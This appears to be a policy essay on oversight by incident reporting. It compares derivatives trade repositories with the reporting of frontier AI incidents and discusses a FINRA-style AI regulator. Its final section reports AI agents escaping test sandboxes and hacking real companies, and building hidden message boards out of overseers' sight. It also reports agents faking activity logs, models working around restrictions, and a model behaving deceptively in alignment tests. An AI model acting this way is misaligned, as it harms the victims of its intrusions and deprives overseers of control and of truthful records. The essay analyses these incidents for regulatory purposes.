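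### A FINRA for AI

In 2026 the American debate moved to a different model, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for securities brokers. Brokers have to join FINRA and pay for it, and the SEC supervises it and can change its rules. An AI version would probably see more of the developers' records than any existing office does, because its staff would inspect the companies.

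*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) describes how quickly the idea of a FINRA-style body for AI spread. Thomas proposed it in April, and Google adopted the structure in a policy paper in June. In July, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said he wanted such a body operating before the end of the year. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for one that would report to the SEC, and that the White House was reviewing the plan.

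In Thomas's design, the body's rules would bind every company with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ operations. The body's staff would audit developers from the choice of training data to monitoring after release, and a model would have to pass safety tests before any use, including internal use. This would close the gap in the registry proposals. A federal agency built around the Commerce Department's testing center would approve the rules and could punish the body for failing to enforce them.

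The developers might run the body for their own benefit. To prevent this, Thomas would give independent members a majority on the board, as on FINRA's, which has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. The supervising agency would decide which companies are covered, because existing members might choose criteria that suit themselves. A charge on companies that sell computing power would fund the body, so that no one developer could threaten to withhold the money. Google and Microsoft both sell computing power and develop models, which weakens this last protection.

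Developers would also lend staff to the committees that draft the rules. That would keep the rules up to date, but an engineer on loan from one company should not be able to read another company's incident reports. Thomas would separate the enforcement staff who do the audits from the technical staff who design the tests. A body like this would need an equally firm rule about who may read the reports.

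The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that existing agencies are poorly equipped to evaluate frontier AI but doubts that a single private regulator would stay private. In the 1930s, the SEC's chairman wanted the exchanges to govern themselves while the government kept a shotgun "behind the door". In 1975, Congress gave the SEC much more power over the exchanges' rules and discipline. More recently, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a member through an expedited process before the SEC reviewed the case. If an AI body could keep a company's model off the market, courts would demand similar supervision, which would cause the delays that the body's supporters hoped to avoid.

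Cato would instead charter several specialized bodies, each under an agency with expertise in the subject. One for cyberattacks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biology to the Department of Health and Human Services. Their evaluators could compete and check each other's work, which would expose any that were too lenient. Cato acknowledges that developers might shop around for the easiest body, so it wants a common federal minimum standard.

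The constitutional objection is serious, and Thomas accepts much of it by requiring government approval of every rule. But Cato's alternative could repeat the split between the CFTC and the SEC. The same general-purpose model can help someone write malicious software and design a virus, so its records would be held in at least two places. Cato would leave decisions that compel disclosure to a federal agency. That agency could receive all the reports and pass them to the specialized bodies. This would preserve competition among testers without dividing the data.

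### One holder or several

A single holder could see all the reports and would cost less than several. Ten developers reporting separately to six authorities need 60 arrangements for filing and follow-up questions, but 16 are enough if the developers report to one office that passes the data to the authorities. With so few developers the saving is modest, so the complete view is the better reason for a single holder.

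Keeping all the reports with one holder would also give thieves a single target. McKernon and colleagues list registry contents that a thief might want, including the location of data centers, the names of people with access to a model, details of its design, and test results that suggest how to misuse it. A thief can use a bank's stolen swap positions to trade against the bank, while someone who steals AI test results might learn which model is best at breaking into computers and how to get around its safeguards. Giving complete copies to several offices would be worse, because the thief could choose the one with the weakest security.

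AIG's American regulators each knew about part of its trouble but did not combine what they knew, which is an argument for keeping one record. European authorities, however, left the swaps business to one of those regulators, which misjudged it. A second regulator with the same information might have judged it differently.

These examples support having one record with several readers rather than one office that does everything. The FSB's central index could be adapted so that each authority keeps its own reports and a shared index lists only the developer, a code for the model, the date and the office that holds the report. Anyone who broke into the index would learn little, but an official in New York could see that California had a relevant report and ask for it. The official would still need the right to read it, and as the indemnity clause showed, arranging that can take longer than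 setting up the computer systems.

Every additional reader also needs staff who understand the reports. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, and thinks Congress would never let a civil servant earn that much. At that salary, a team of 20 would cost $20 million a year, about as much as the €19 million a year that European authorities reported spending on their derivatives and securities data. If California, New York, Illinois, Washington and Brussels each hired such a team, they would need 100 engineers and would have to compete with the developers to hire them.

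A private body funded by industry could pay these salaries more easily. McKernon and colleagues would accept slower and perhaps less expert work at first, so that the government learns to do it itself. Their approach looks better for simple notices and incident reports, which an intelligent official can learn to read without having trained a model. Judging whether a developer's tests were any good takes more specialized knowledge, so the higher pay may be worth the risk of capture there.

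## What supervisors saw and missed with derivatives data

Derivatives supervisors have had trade reports, and some staff to read them, for more than a decade. Four market shocks in that time show how much the reports helped. Supervisors benefit most from a warning in time to act, and next most from a clear picture during the crisis. An explanation a year or two later is less useful, though it may help with the next crisis.

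### The Swiss franc in January 2015

Starting in September 2011, the Swiss National Bank kept the euro from falling below 1.20 francs. At 9:30 a.m. London time on January 15, 2015, it surprised the market by abandoning this floor. Within 20 minutes a euro bought 0.85 francs, so the franc had gained about 41 percent. The franc then lost most of that gain, and the euro settled at about 1.05 francs.

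*Gauging market dynamics using trade repository data* (Cielinska, Joseph and colleagues, 2017) reconstructed that morning for the Bank of England. It used five months of reports to DTCC's European repository on currency options and forwards (agreements to exchange currencies later at a price set today). The reports of new trades and updates came to about 100 million rows. Of these, 3.5 million involved francs, and 2.5 million of those concerned trades made in the five months. Removing duplicates, such as the second party's report of the same trade, left 380,000 trades. The researchers also had to sort about 9,000 firms into corporate groups, largely by matching names, because no database showed which subsidiaries belonged to which bank. They estimate that they could see more than half of the world market.

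In the first five minutes after the announcement, firms made 268 euro-franc forward trades, nearly 60 times the usual number, but most were small. Eleven of the 16 biggest dealers were active in the first 20 minutes. Only three of them appeared to be supplying francs or euros to customers, while the rest traded mainly with one another. Customers who wanted francs therefore found few sellers, which may explain why the price overshot. In the next 20 minutes five dealers were serving customers, and the price recovered.

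A survey could not have shown this, because it would not have recorded who traded with whom at 9:45. But the researchers finished their paper in January 2017, almost two years after the event. The Bank received each day's data at least a day late, so no team could have used it to watch the market during those 40 minutes.

Repository data could have shown who would lose if a central bank changed its policy, though not that it was about to do so. Hedge funds had more than $100 billion of gross positions in franc derivatives before the announcement, and an official could have added up those positions in December 2014 and seen that the funds were, on balance, betting against the franc.

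The total would have been rough. Some firms confused the buyer with the seller, and one large firm gave 11:59 p.m. as the time of every trade. Supervisors also could not identify barrier options from the reports. These contracts start or stop when the exchange rate crosses a set level, so they would have mattered a lot on a day when the rate moved by 41 percent.

### Archegos in March 2021

Archegos Capital Management was a family office, a firm that invests one family's money, and US rules exempted it from the confidential reports that hedge funds file. It bet on the shares of a few companies, mostly in technology, through total return swaps with several banks. The banks usually bought the shares as a hedge.

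ESMA's *Leverage and derivatives* (2022), a study of Archegos's collapse, puts the firm's positions at about six times its capital. If a bank requires initial margin of 20 percent, an investor with $100 million can take a $500 million position. The investor then loses half its money if the shares fall 10 percent, and all of it if they fall 20 percent. At Credit Suisse, the average initial margin on Archegos's swaps dropped from 20 percent to 7.5 percent in 2019.

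On March 22, 2021, one of the shares fell by almost 7 percent, and others followed. Archegos could not meet its margin calls and defaulted on March 26. The banks now had to bear the losses on the shares they held, and prices fell further as they sold. Together they lost more than $10 billion, including $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse.

Each of them had seen only part of the position, and so had the authorities.

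| Who | What they could see before the default |
|---|---|
| Each bank | Its own swaps with Archegos |
| The public | No stakes in Archegos's name, because the American rule on disclosing stakes above 5 percent did not count swaps |
| The SEC | No swap reports, because its reporting rules took effect in November 2021 |
| The Bank of England | Swaps with British firms, which reached about £40 billion |
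| EU authorities | Swaps with eight firms in six banking groups |

ESMA's researchers found in the European data that Archegos's swaps had grown by about 180 percent during 2020. Most of these were with British banks, which stopped reporting to EU repositories when the Brexit transition ended that December. In the remaining data, the notional amount rose by 365 percent between mid-January and mid-March 2021. Five stocks made up 80 percent of the bets on rising prices. Archegos's position in one of them was 35 times as large in mid-March as in the previous August.

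ESMA concluded that warning signs had been visible two months before Archegos defaulted. The Bank of England's *Shining a light on hidden leverage* (2025) adds that Archegos ranked near the top of the British data on equity swaps by both size and growth. But ESMA published its study fourteen months after the default, and neither account mentions an official who noticed the positions as they grew.

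Of the four cases, Archegos is the best evidence that repositories hold useful warnings and that those warnings can go unread. It is a little unfair to compare the officials of early 2021 with ESMA's researchers, who knew which name to look for. The officials would have had to pick Archegos out of many thousands of firms, some of which were growing quickly for harmless reasons.

The European data also understated how serious the position was. In the stock ESMA followed most closely, the reported swaps came to just over 3 percent of the freely traded shares. According to the SEC's later complaint, which ESMA cites, Archegos held more than half the shares of five companies by the end of March, through swaps and direct purchases.

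The banks could not have used the data to protect themselves either. *Emir data may have exposed Archegos, but not in real time*, a Risk.net article, reports that risk officers doubted regulators' data would prevent a repeat, since only supervisors could see the reports on each firm. A supervisor who noticed the build-up could have told a bank to check its margin, but might not have been free to explain why. In *Risks from leverage*, a speech given as a Bank of England official, Breeden (2022) said lenders should demand more information about a client's total borrowing. This is a more direct remedy, because a bank can refuse to trade with a client who won't provide it.

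The Bank of England now has a tool that plots each firm's total position in a market against its growth over three months. Staff look more closely at firms that are both large and growing fast. They can also see how a firm has divided a position among its brokers, using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each broker's share:

one broker: 1² = 1

five equal brokers: 5 × 0.2² = 0.2

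A low figure on a very large position is a possible sign of trouble, because no single broker can see most of the position. But a careful client may also use five brokers in case one fails. The Bank of England treats the results as a reason to investigate, and warns that the tool misses trades without a British party and may miss hedges in other markets. The tool would very probably have flagged Archegos. The Bank doesn't say how often it flags harmless firms, and that rate largely determines whether busy supervisors will take the results seriously.

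### British pension funds in September 2022

Many British pension schemes owe their members pensions for decades. The present value of those promises rises when interest rates fall, so the schemes hold gilts (British government bonds), which also gain value then. To keep some money for shares, some schemes use liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which hold more gilts than their investors' money could buy. The funds borrow much of the difference through repo, in which they sell gilts for cash and agree to buy them back later. The funds also use interest rate and inflation swaps.

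Suppose a fund has £100 million of its own and borrows £200 million to hold £300 million of gilts. The price of these gilts falls by about 15 percent for each percentage point that yields rise. If yields go up by 1.3 points, the fund loses

£300 million × 0.15 × 1.3 = £58.5 million

The fund now has £41.5 million of capital and holds £5.80 of gilts for each pound of it, up from £3. Its lenders want more collateral, so it must find cash or sell gilts. If many funds sell at once, gilt prices fall again and lenders ask for even more collateral.

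Yields on 30-year gilts rose by 1.3 percentage points within days in late September 2022, when the government announced its "Growth Plan". According to Cunliffe (2022), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, staff worked through the night of September 27 to design a rescue, and the Bank announced it late the next morning. Those yields fell by more than a percentage point that day. The Bank bought £19.3 billion of gilts over 13 days.

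Only a minority of the demands for cash came from derivatives. *Lifting the lid on a liquidity crisis* (Henning, Jurkatis and colleagues, 2023) combines British data on derivatives, repo and bond trades. It estimates that LDI and pension funds faced about £66 billion of margin calls between the government's announcement and the Bank's, of which about 80 percent, or £53 billion, was on repo. An official who had searched only a derivatives repository would have found roughly £13 billion. The other £53 billion was in the daily repo data that the Bank also collected. The true total is probably higher than £66 billion, because the data were incomplete.

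The Bank had studied the danger of such a crisis in 2018. In a House of Lords debate transcribed in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 1st November 2022* (2022), Baroness Penn said for the government that the 2018 exercise tested an immediate one-percentage-point rise in yields. The actual rise was about a third larger. Pensions Expert's *LDI funds sold 23bn of gilts during market turmoil* reports a more serious gap, which the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, later acknowledged. The exercise covered about 85 percent of the LDI market and left out pooled funds, in which many smaller schemes invest together.

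Breeden said the trouble was worst in those pooled funds. Their investors typically had a week or two to send more money, which was far too slow. They also had limited liability, so they did not have to put in more than they had already invested. A repository doesn't record how long a pension trustee has to move cash, so the Bank could have learned this only by asking the funds.

Other facts were in the data, or nearly so. *An anatomy of the 2022 gilt market crisis*, a Bank of England study, found that three firms made more than 70 percent of the sector's gilt sales to the main dealers. It also found that firms with larger interest rate exposures in repo and swaps before the crisis came under more pressure to sell. If supervisors had combined the two sets of data in August, they could have drawn up a short list of firms to telephone.

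Combining such records takes a lot of work, but the Bank's researchers have done it more than once. In *Hedging, market concentration and monetary policy*, Pinter and Walker merged data on gilts, swaps, options and futures to estimate how much individual funds stood to gain or lose when interest rates moved. Regular supervision lagged behind. According to the pensions magazine IPE, a parliamentary committee found in 2023 that the Pensions Regulator lacked the data to check whether schemes were following its new guidance on LDI.

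### Credit default swaps on banks in March 2023

In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank failed and UBS agreed to take over Credit Suisse. The price of protection against default by other European banks swung sharply, and people again asked whether the market for this protection, known as credit default swaps, was too opaque.

In 2023 the authorities already had the reports and used them at once. ESMA says national regulators searched EU derivatives data to find out whether firms in their countries had exposures to the European banks or the American regional banks then in trouble. In September 2008, it took weeks to find out how much the sellers of protection on Lehman would owe. ESMA doesn't say what the regulators found in 2023 or whether it changed any decision, so the case is evidence that they got answers faster, but not necessarily that the answers were more useful.

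The data could also help officials answer a question peculiar to that month, which is whether a jump in the price of a bank's CDS came from one buyer or many. Most CDS on single companies rarely trade, so one modest purchase can move the price, and a frightened depositor may take the new price as a sign that the bank is failing. Officials can look up who bought, but firms have until the next day to report a trade, and depositors can move their money within hours.

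Scott O'Malia, who had complained as a CFTC commissioner in 2013 that his staff could not find the London Whale, was now chief executive of ISDA. He replied to the critics that regulators could see "who is trading what, when and in what size," and that clearing had made the market safer. Clearing houses handled 83.7 percent of the credit derivatives trading reported under the CFTC's rules in 2022, by notional amount, but this was mostly trading in indices. For CDS on single companies, which people were worried about, the share was 58.7 percent in the week ending March 24.

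### Stress tests, maps and public prices

Researchers have also used repository data to study risks before they cause a crisis. The European Systemic Risk Board can read the reports from all EU countries, and in 2016 it published a first description of the EU-wide data, *Shedding light on dark markets*, by Abad, Aldasoro and colleagues. A description like this shows which dealers connect the rest of the market, but researchers have to simulate a shock to find out whether those connections are dangerous.

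*Contagion in the CDS Market* (Paddrik, Rajan and Young, 2016), a working paper from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, calculates how much variation margin each firm trading credit default swaps would suddenly owe in a severe market scenario that the Federal Reserve uses to test banks. It uses DTCC's records of who had sold protection to whom.

A shortage at one firm can spread to others. Suppose firm A owes B $10 million but has only $6 million. B has $2 million of its own and owes C $9 million. B could have paid C if A had paid in full, but now B has only $8 million and is $1 million short. Paddrik and colleagues followed such shortages through the whole network. They found that several firms at the edge of the network, which had sold much more protection than they had bought, contributed more to contagion than the clearing house at the center. AIG was a firm of this kind,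 and a result like this could have justified a closer look at it in 2006.

Loon and Zhong (2016), in *Does Dodd-Frank Affect OTC Transaction Costs and Liquidity?*, studied whether the prices that American repositories publish make trading cheaper. They measured the cost of trading as the gap between the prices of published trades in CDS indices and the prices dealers were quoting at the same time. They found that the market became more liquid after publication began at the end of 2012.

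This improvement is some evidence against the fear that publication would drive dealers away, although the rules protect dealers by hiding the full size of the largest trades. Other reforms, including compulsory clearing for many index contracts, arrived at nearly the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from publication. Indices are also the most heavily traded part of the CDS market, so the result may not apply to a contract that trades twice a month.

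### Whether the warnings were already in the data

After Archegos, the gilt crisis and turmoil in energy markets, some regulators asked whether they could see enough of the derivatives market. ISDA's *Hidden in Plain Sight?* (2023) argued that they already received most of the data they needed but were not making good use of it.

ISDA pointed to four kinds of data. Identity codes show who the parties are and, with some extra work, which group they belong to. Notional amounts show sudden growth. Daily valuations show who is losing money. Risk measures show how much a contract would gain or lose if the market moved. For an interest rate swap, the usual measure is the DV01, the change in value when rates move by one basis point. Regulators can calculate it from the reported terms and public market prices. A swap with a DV01 of €80,000 would gain or lose about €8 million if rates moved by one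 percentage point. An official could do this calculation for every swap a pension fund holds to see how much cash the fund might need.

The paper's main example was ESMA's study of Archegos. It also cited an analysis by SEC staff of equity swap reports from 8,523 firms. To clean the data, the staff had to remove trades in currencies that don't exist and single reports of more than $1 trillion. They could consistently identify only 72 percent of the securities behind the swaps, and left out the rest. ISDA presents this as proof that the work is possible. I agree for a study of the market as a whole, but an official looking for the next Archegos would worry that its swaps might be among the 28 percent left out.

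ISDA wanted regulators to invest in data cleaning and automatic alerts, and to sign more agreements to share their data. In a shorter version of the argument, O'Malia wrote that "simply asking for more data" would not solve the problem. ISDA represents the firms that would have to supply any additional data, so it has an interest in this conclusion. ISDA's earlier *Are financial regulators still flying blind when it comes to derivatives exposures?* (2014) was also optimistic. It cited a finding that DTCC's repository had captured 100 percent of outstanding CDS, measured against a global survey, although CFTC staff could still barely use the data at the time.

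The regulators partly agree with this. The Bank of England receives about 100 million rows of derivatives data a day and says it needed significant investment and training to use them. But Breeden complained that the data gave "only a partial view" of a fund's borrowing. The data often did not link what a fund had borrowed to what it had bought, and they left out business in other countries. She wanted better disclosure from the funds as well as better tools.

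ISDA is right about Archegos. British and EU authorities had reports that showed Archegos growing very fast, and US authorities would have had them too if the SEC's rules had started on time. The gilt crisis doesn't support ISDA's case well, because four-fifths of the margin calls were outside derivatives and the worst problem was that pension schemes moved cash too slowly. ISDA's four kinds of data also leave out collateral, although AIG, Archegos and the LDI funds all got into trouble when they could not meet demands for it.

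### Everyday use and its cost

Supervisors now use the data routinely. According to ESMA, national regulators consulted them almost daily during the energy crisis of 2022 and 2023 to monitor the market and prepare possible responses. This is perhaps the best example of the data helping supervisors while a crisis was still under way. In quieter periods, automated dashboards show regulators the exposures of different kinds of firms and how much collateral they hold. Regulators also check whether firms clear the trades they are required to clear and exchange the margin they owe.

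Other uses have little to do with crises. ESMA uses the data to decide which financial benchmarks are important enough to need closer supervision, and to set the size at which a company must start clearing its trades. The European Central Bank uses them to compare banks with their peers and to study links between banks and investment funds. Its financial stability staff still find poor data quality a significant obstacle. By 2025, ESMA had counted more than 400 projects at national regulators to build supervisory software, and the regulators had shared the code for over 20 tools for others to use.

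Firms bear most of the cost of reporting. ESMA's estimate for the three EU reporting systems comes to between €10 billion and €42 billion over ten years, and derivatives account for only part of that. Archegos cost its banks more than $10 billion, so the systems would roughly pay for themselves if they prevented one such loss in a decade at the lower estimate, or four at the higher. There is no good evidence yet that they have prevented any.

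This calculation leaves out the benefit of quick answers in a panic, which nobody has estimated. It also counts the banks' losses as losses to society, although some of the money went to other traders. The far smaller sum the authorities spend on using the data is easier to judge. If they had spent twice as much and an additional analyst had noticed Archegos in February 2021, the banks would have had a month to ask for more margin.

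## What authorities learned, and when, in the AI incidents of 2026

Derivatives supervisors had reports that showed Archegos growing, though nobody seems to have acted on them in time. When AI models began breaking into other organizations' computers in 2026, the authorities had few reports. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google acknowledged such incidents between July and September. Much of what officials learned came from companies that had no clear legal duty to tell them.

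### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but they found a way to get online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the last comes from Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026).

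| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent (a model working through a task on its own) using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| July 5 | Security staff open an incident after agents cause an outage; their repairs happen to erase the message board |
| July 8 | Agents get back onto the internet and rebuild the board |
| July 11–12 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
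| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its own agents to the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and the public |
| July 23 | A White House official says the president's technology adviser has had a briefing |

The leaders who handled the July 5 outage did not know about the message board that the other team had seen in May. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed the hacking only after the FBI had heard about it, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). If so, the FBI knew there was a victim before OpenAI knew its models were responsible.

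On July 31 an official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the European Commission before going public (*EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*). OpenAI made the connection on July 20 and published on July 21, so it must have told the Commission within about a day.

The fuller story came out five weeks later, on August 26, when OpenAI published a technical report showing that it had missed or failed to act on several warning signs, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes. METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organizations, published their own investigation the same day. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents had found the message board and 700 had joined the attack. But OpenAI limited the investigators to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, so they could not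 establish what its staff had known in May, which a regulator would surely want to know. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company had responded.

### Anthropic's search through its records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began searching 141,006 test runs on July 23 and by the next day had found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. The earliest was in April. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake.

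In one case the model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In another it published a harmful software package that 15 real systems installed within about an hour. Anthropic notified the three organizations on July 27 and told the public on July 30. The two organizations Anthropic had been in touch with by then had not noticed anything.

This first search missed a case from January. Anthropic staff found it in August while collecting records for METR, and the company disclosed it on September 9. By then it had searched about 481 million records. An initial pass flagged 9.2 million of them, or 2 percent, which Claude then reviewed. That search found no other cases as serious as the four.

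Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures. In September it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favored continuing. An official who relied only on the July account would have had the wrong number of incidents and an incomplete explanation of their cause. The EU's Code of Practice guards against this by requiring updates, which are optional in California.

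On October 9 Anthropic described less serious cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

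In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip went to spam, so it probably did little harm. The police received it the day the model sent it, but they needed Anthropic to tell them where it came from.

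### Cases that other people found

Outside researchers found that OpenAI agents had taken over a dormant German wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another. The agents wrote about 18,000 posts. *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, an article in The Next Web, dates the takeover to the spring. OpenAI confirmed it on September 5, but its leaders had known for weeks, according to Reuters reporting cited in the article. On September 7 the European Commission said it had received an incident report (The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026)).

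In another incident, the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported on August 4 that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during one of the institute's own tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute did not depend on the developer to notice the actions, because it was running the test and had the records.

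In July, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cautioned that silence from Meta and Google DeepMind did not prove that no such incidents had happened there. The caution was justified, because Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during testing (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026), and Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems (The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

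### Where the time went

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer recognized it | When an authority knew, at the latest | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11–12 | July 20 | July 21 (European Commission) | July 16 for the attack, July 21 for OpenAI's part |
| Anthropic's first three cases | From April | July 24 | July 30 (European Commission) | July 30 |
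| Anthropic's fourth case | January | August | September 9, from the public report | September 9 |
| German wiki | Spring | Weeks before September 5 | September 7 (European Commission) | Early September |
| Philadelphia tip | July | About two months later | After Anthropic found it (Philadelphia police) | October |

In most of the incidents, nearly all the delay came before the company knew anything had happened. The earliest of Anthropic's first three cases went unnoticed for about three months, and the company then took six days to publish it. If a law had required a report within 24 hours of discovery, an authority would have learned of the case at most five days sooner.

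California, New York and the EU's Code all start their deadlines when a company discovers an incident or works out that its model was involved, so shortening the deadlines would do little for incidents like Anthropic's. A duty to search test records every week would probably do much more, as long as somebody checked that the search could find such incidents. Anthropic's first search, for example, covered 141,006 runs but left out the set that contained the January case.

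A reporting deadline would have mattered more for the German wiki, if OpenAI's leaders did know about it for weeks. It would also have mattered for Hugging Face if it had started when the team saw the message board in May. A law that sets a deadline from "discovery" must specify whether one team's knowledge is enough or someone senior has to understand what the team found. Requiring senior understanding would give companies a reason to keep their teams from sharing information.

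Victims are sometimes a useful second source. Hugging Face detected its attackers and announced the breach before OpenAI knew it was involved, so an official who had seen both companies' records could have matched them. But the victims Anthropic contacted had noticed nothing, and a victim that does notice an intruder may not know that it is an AI model or whose model it is.

### Whether any law required a report

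On August 10 Jonathan Snow, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the OpenAI case "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. California's definition of losing control of a model requires a death or injury, and nobody was hurt. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) had argued in July that the case showed the need for better rules on sharing information.

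The answer may be less clear than it looked in August. SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, even if nobody is hurt, except in a test designed to provoke such deception. KQED reads the exception as covering OpenAI's test. But OpenAI later disclosed that the agents had first built their message board during training, and the METR investigation found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. Both facts came out 16 days after Snow spoke. Someone would still have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of catastrophe, which is a demanding condition. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

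A definition that requires injury excludes a wide range of incidents between a harmless mistake and a catastrophe. A model that breaks into a hospital's computers and stops before it damages anything would be an excellent early warning, but under this definition the state may hear about the model only after it has hurt someone.

Federal law has a similar gap. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that no general American rule makes a developer disclose dangerous behavior that has not yet caused concrete harm. Public companies have four business days to disclose cybersecurity incidents that matter to investors, and every state requires notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. These laws could apply to some of the 2026 cases. In the most serious of Anthropic's first three cases, the model downloaded user data in bulk. If the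 state laws covered that data, the hacked company might have had to notify its users, but it did not know about the breach until Anthropic called.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face case was reportable but that future ones may not be. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents applies once a model is on the market, and the model chiefly responsible, an internal OpenAI model, was never on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offered to customers, also took part and copied some private data from Hugging Face. Its involvement gives the Commission a better argument that OpenAI had to report the incident, but that argument depends on which models OpenAI happened to be testing together. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI could more easily have argued that the rule did not apply.

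The German wiki case is difficult for a different reason: nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable damage. The Next Web points out that the Code has no obvious deadline for reporting strange behavior without consequences, but OpenAI filed a report anyway.

### What California and the EU have said about reports

The reports California receives are confidential, and the state has published almost nothing about them. Its first yearly summary is not due until 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Outsiders cannot tell how many incident reports the state has received, if any, or whether the companies' summaries of internal risks mentioned anything like the events of the summer.

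The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent a report on the wiki but would not say when. The law requires a report "without undue delay", so outsiders need the date to judge whether OpenAI complied. A Commission spokesperson also told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a later incident known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

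By mid-October the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about the Hugging Face case and Anthropic's first three. It had already judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring how models are used. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) notes doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from testing.

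The requests are the best evidence so far that a legal power to ask questions adds something to voluntary disclosure. The Commission gained its full enforcement powers on August 2, less than two weeks after OpenAI's public disclosure, and used the companies' first accounts to decide what else to ask. What it learned is not yet public.

### A model that OpenAI did not release

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

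OpenAI had no incident to report to California because nothing had gone wrong outside the company, and its next summary of internal risks might not have mentioned the model. The European Commission may have known from a compute notice that the model existed, but it would not receive the Model Report and the test results if the release was canceled. Federal testers may have seen the model under one of the voluntary arrangements. Officials without such access would have learned about it only from the press.

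A regulator could use such results. If one company's training methods have made a model more deceptive, another company may be about to make the same mistake, and the first company can still use the model internally. But a company that had to report every failed test might run fewer tests or set easier ones. A short confidential notice that a developer had canceled a release for safety reasons would create less of this incentive than a duty to report all the results, and an official could then decide whether to ask for more.

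### What the developers did without being told to

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing within a day of connecting its agents to the Hugging Face attack. Its later candor also hurt it, since its August report made the missed warnings public. It quarantined the internal model's weights and delayed some of its largest training runs. In August it also announced that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical safety threshold for cyberattacks, and that it had paused some internal work on the model until security improved (Fortune, 2026). By then OpenAI, which had opposed California's stricter 2024 bill, was asking the state to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, another article in The Next Web.

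Anthropic's July disclosure is stronger evidence than OpenAI's that voluntary reporting can work. Hugging Face had already announced its breach, so OpenAI's part might well have become public anyway. The organizations Anthropic contacted had noticed nothing, so the company could probably have kept quiet. It later corrected its account and gave METR much broader access than OpenAI had given, including permission to interview employees who could share confidential information.

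These disclosures also led to others. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's announcement and urged other developers to do the same. A confidential report to one state office would not have had this effect unless the office had warned the other companies.

The record is a much weaker argument for relying on companies' goodwill. Reuters' account of the German wiki suggests that a company may wait to disclose an incident until outsiders are about to expose it, and nobody can count the incidents that companies have found and kept to themselves. OpenAI called the wiki case a reason for the industry to agree on reporting standards and promised a disclosure framework.

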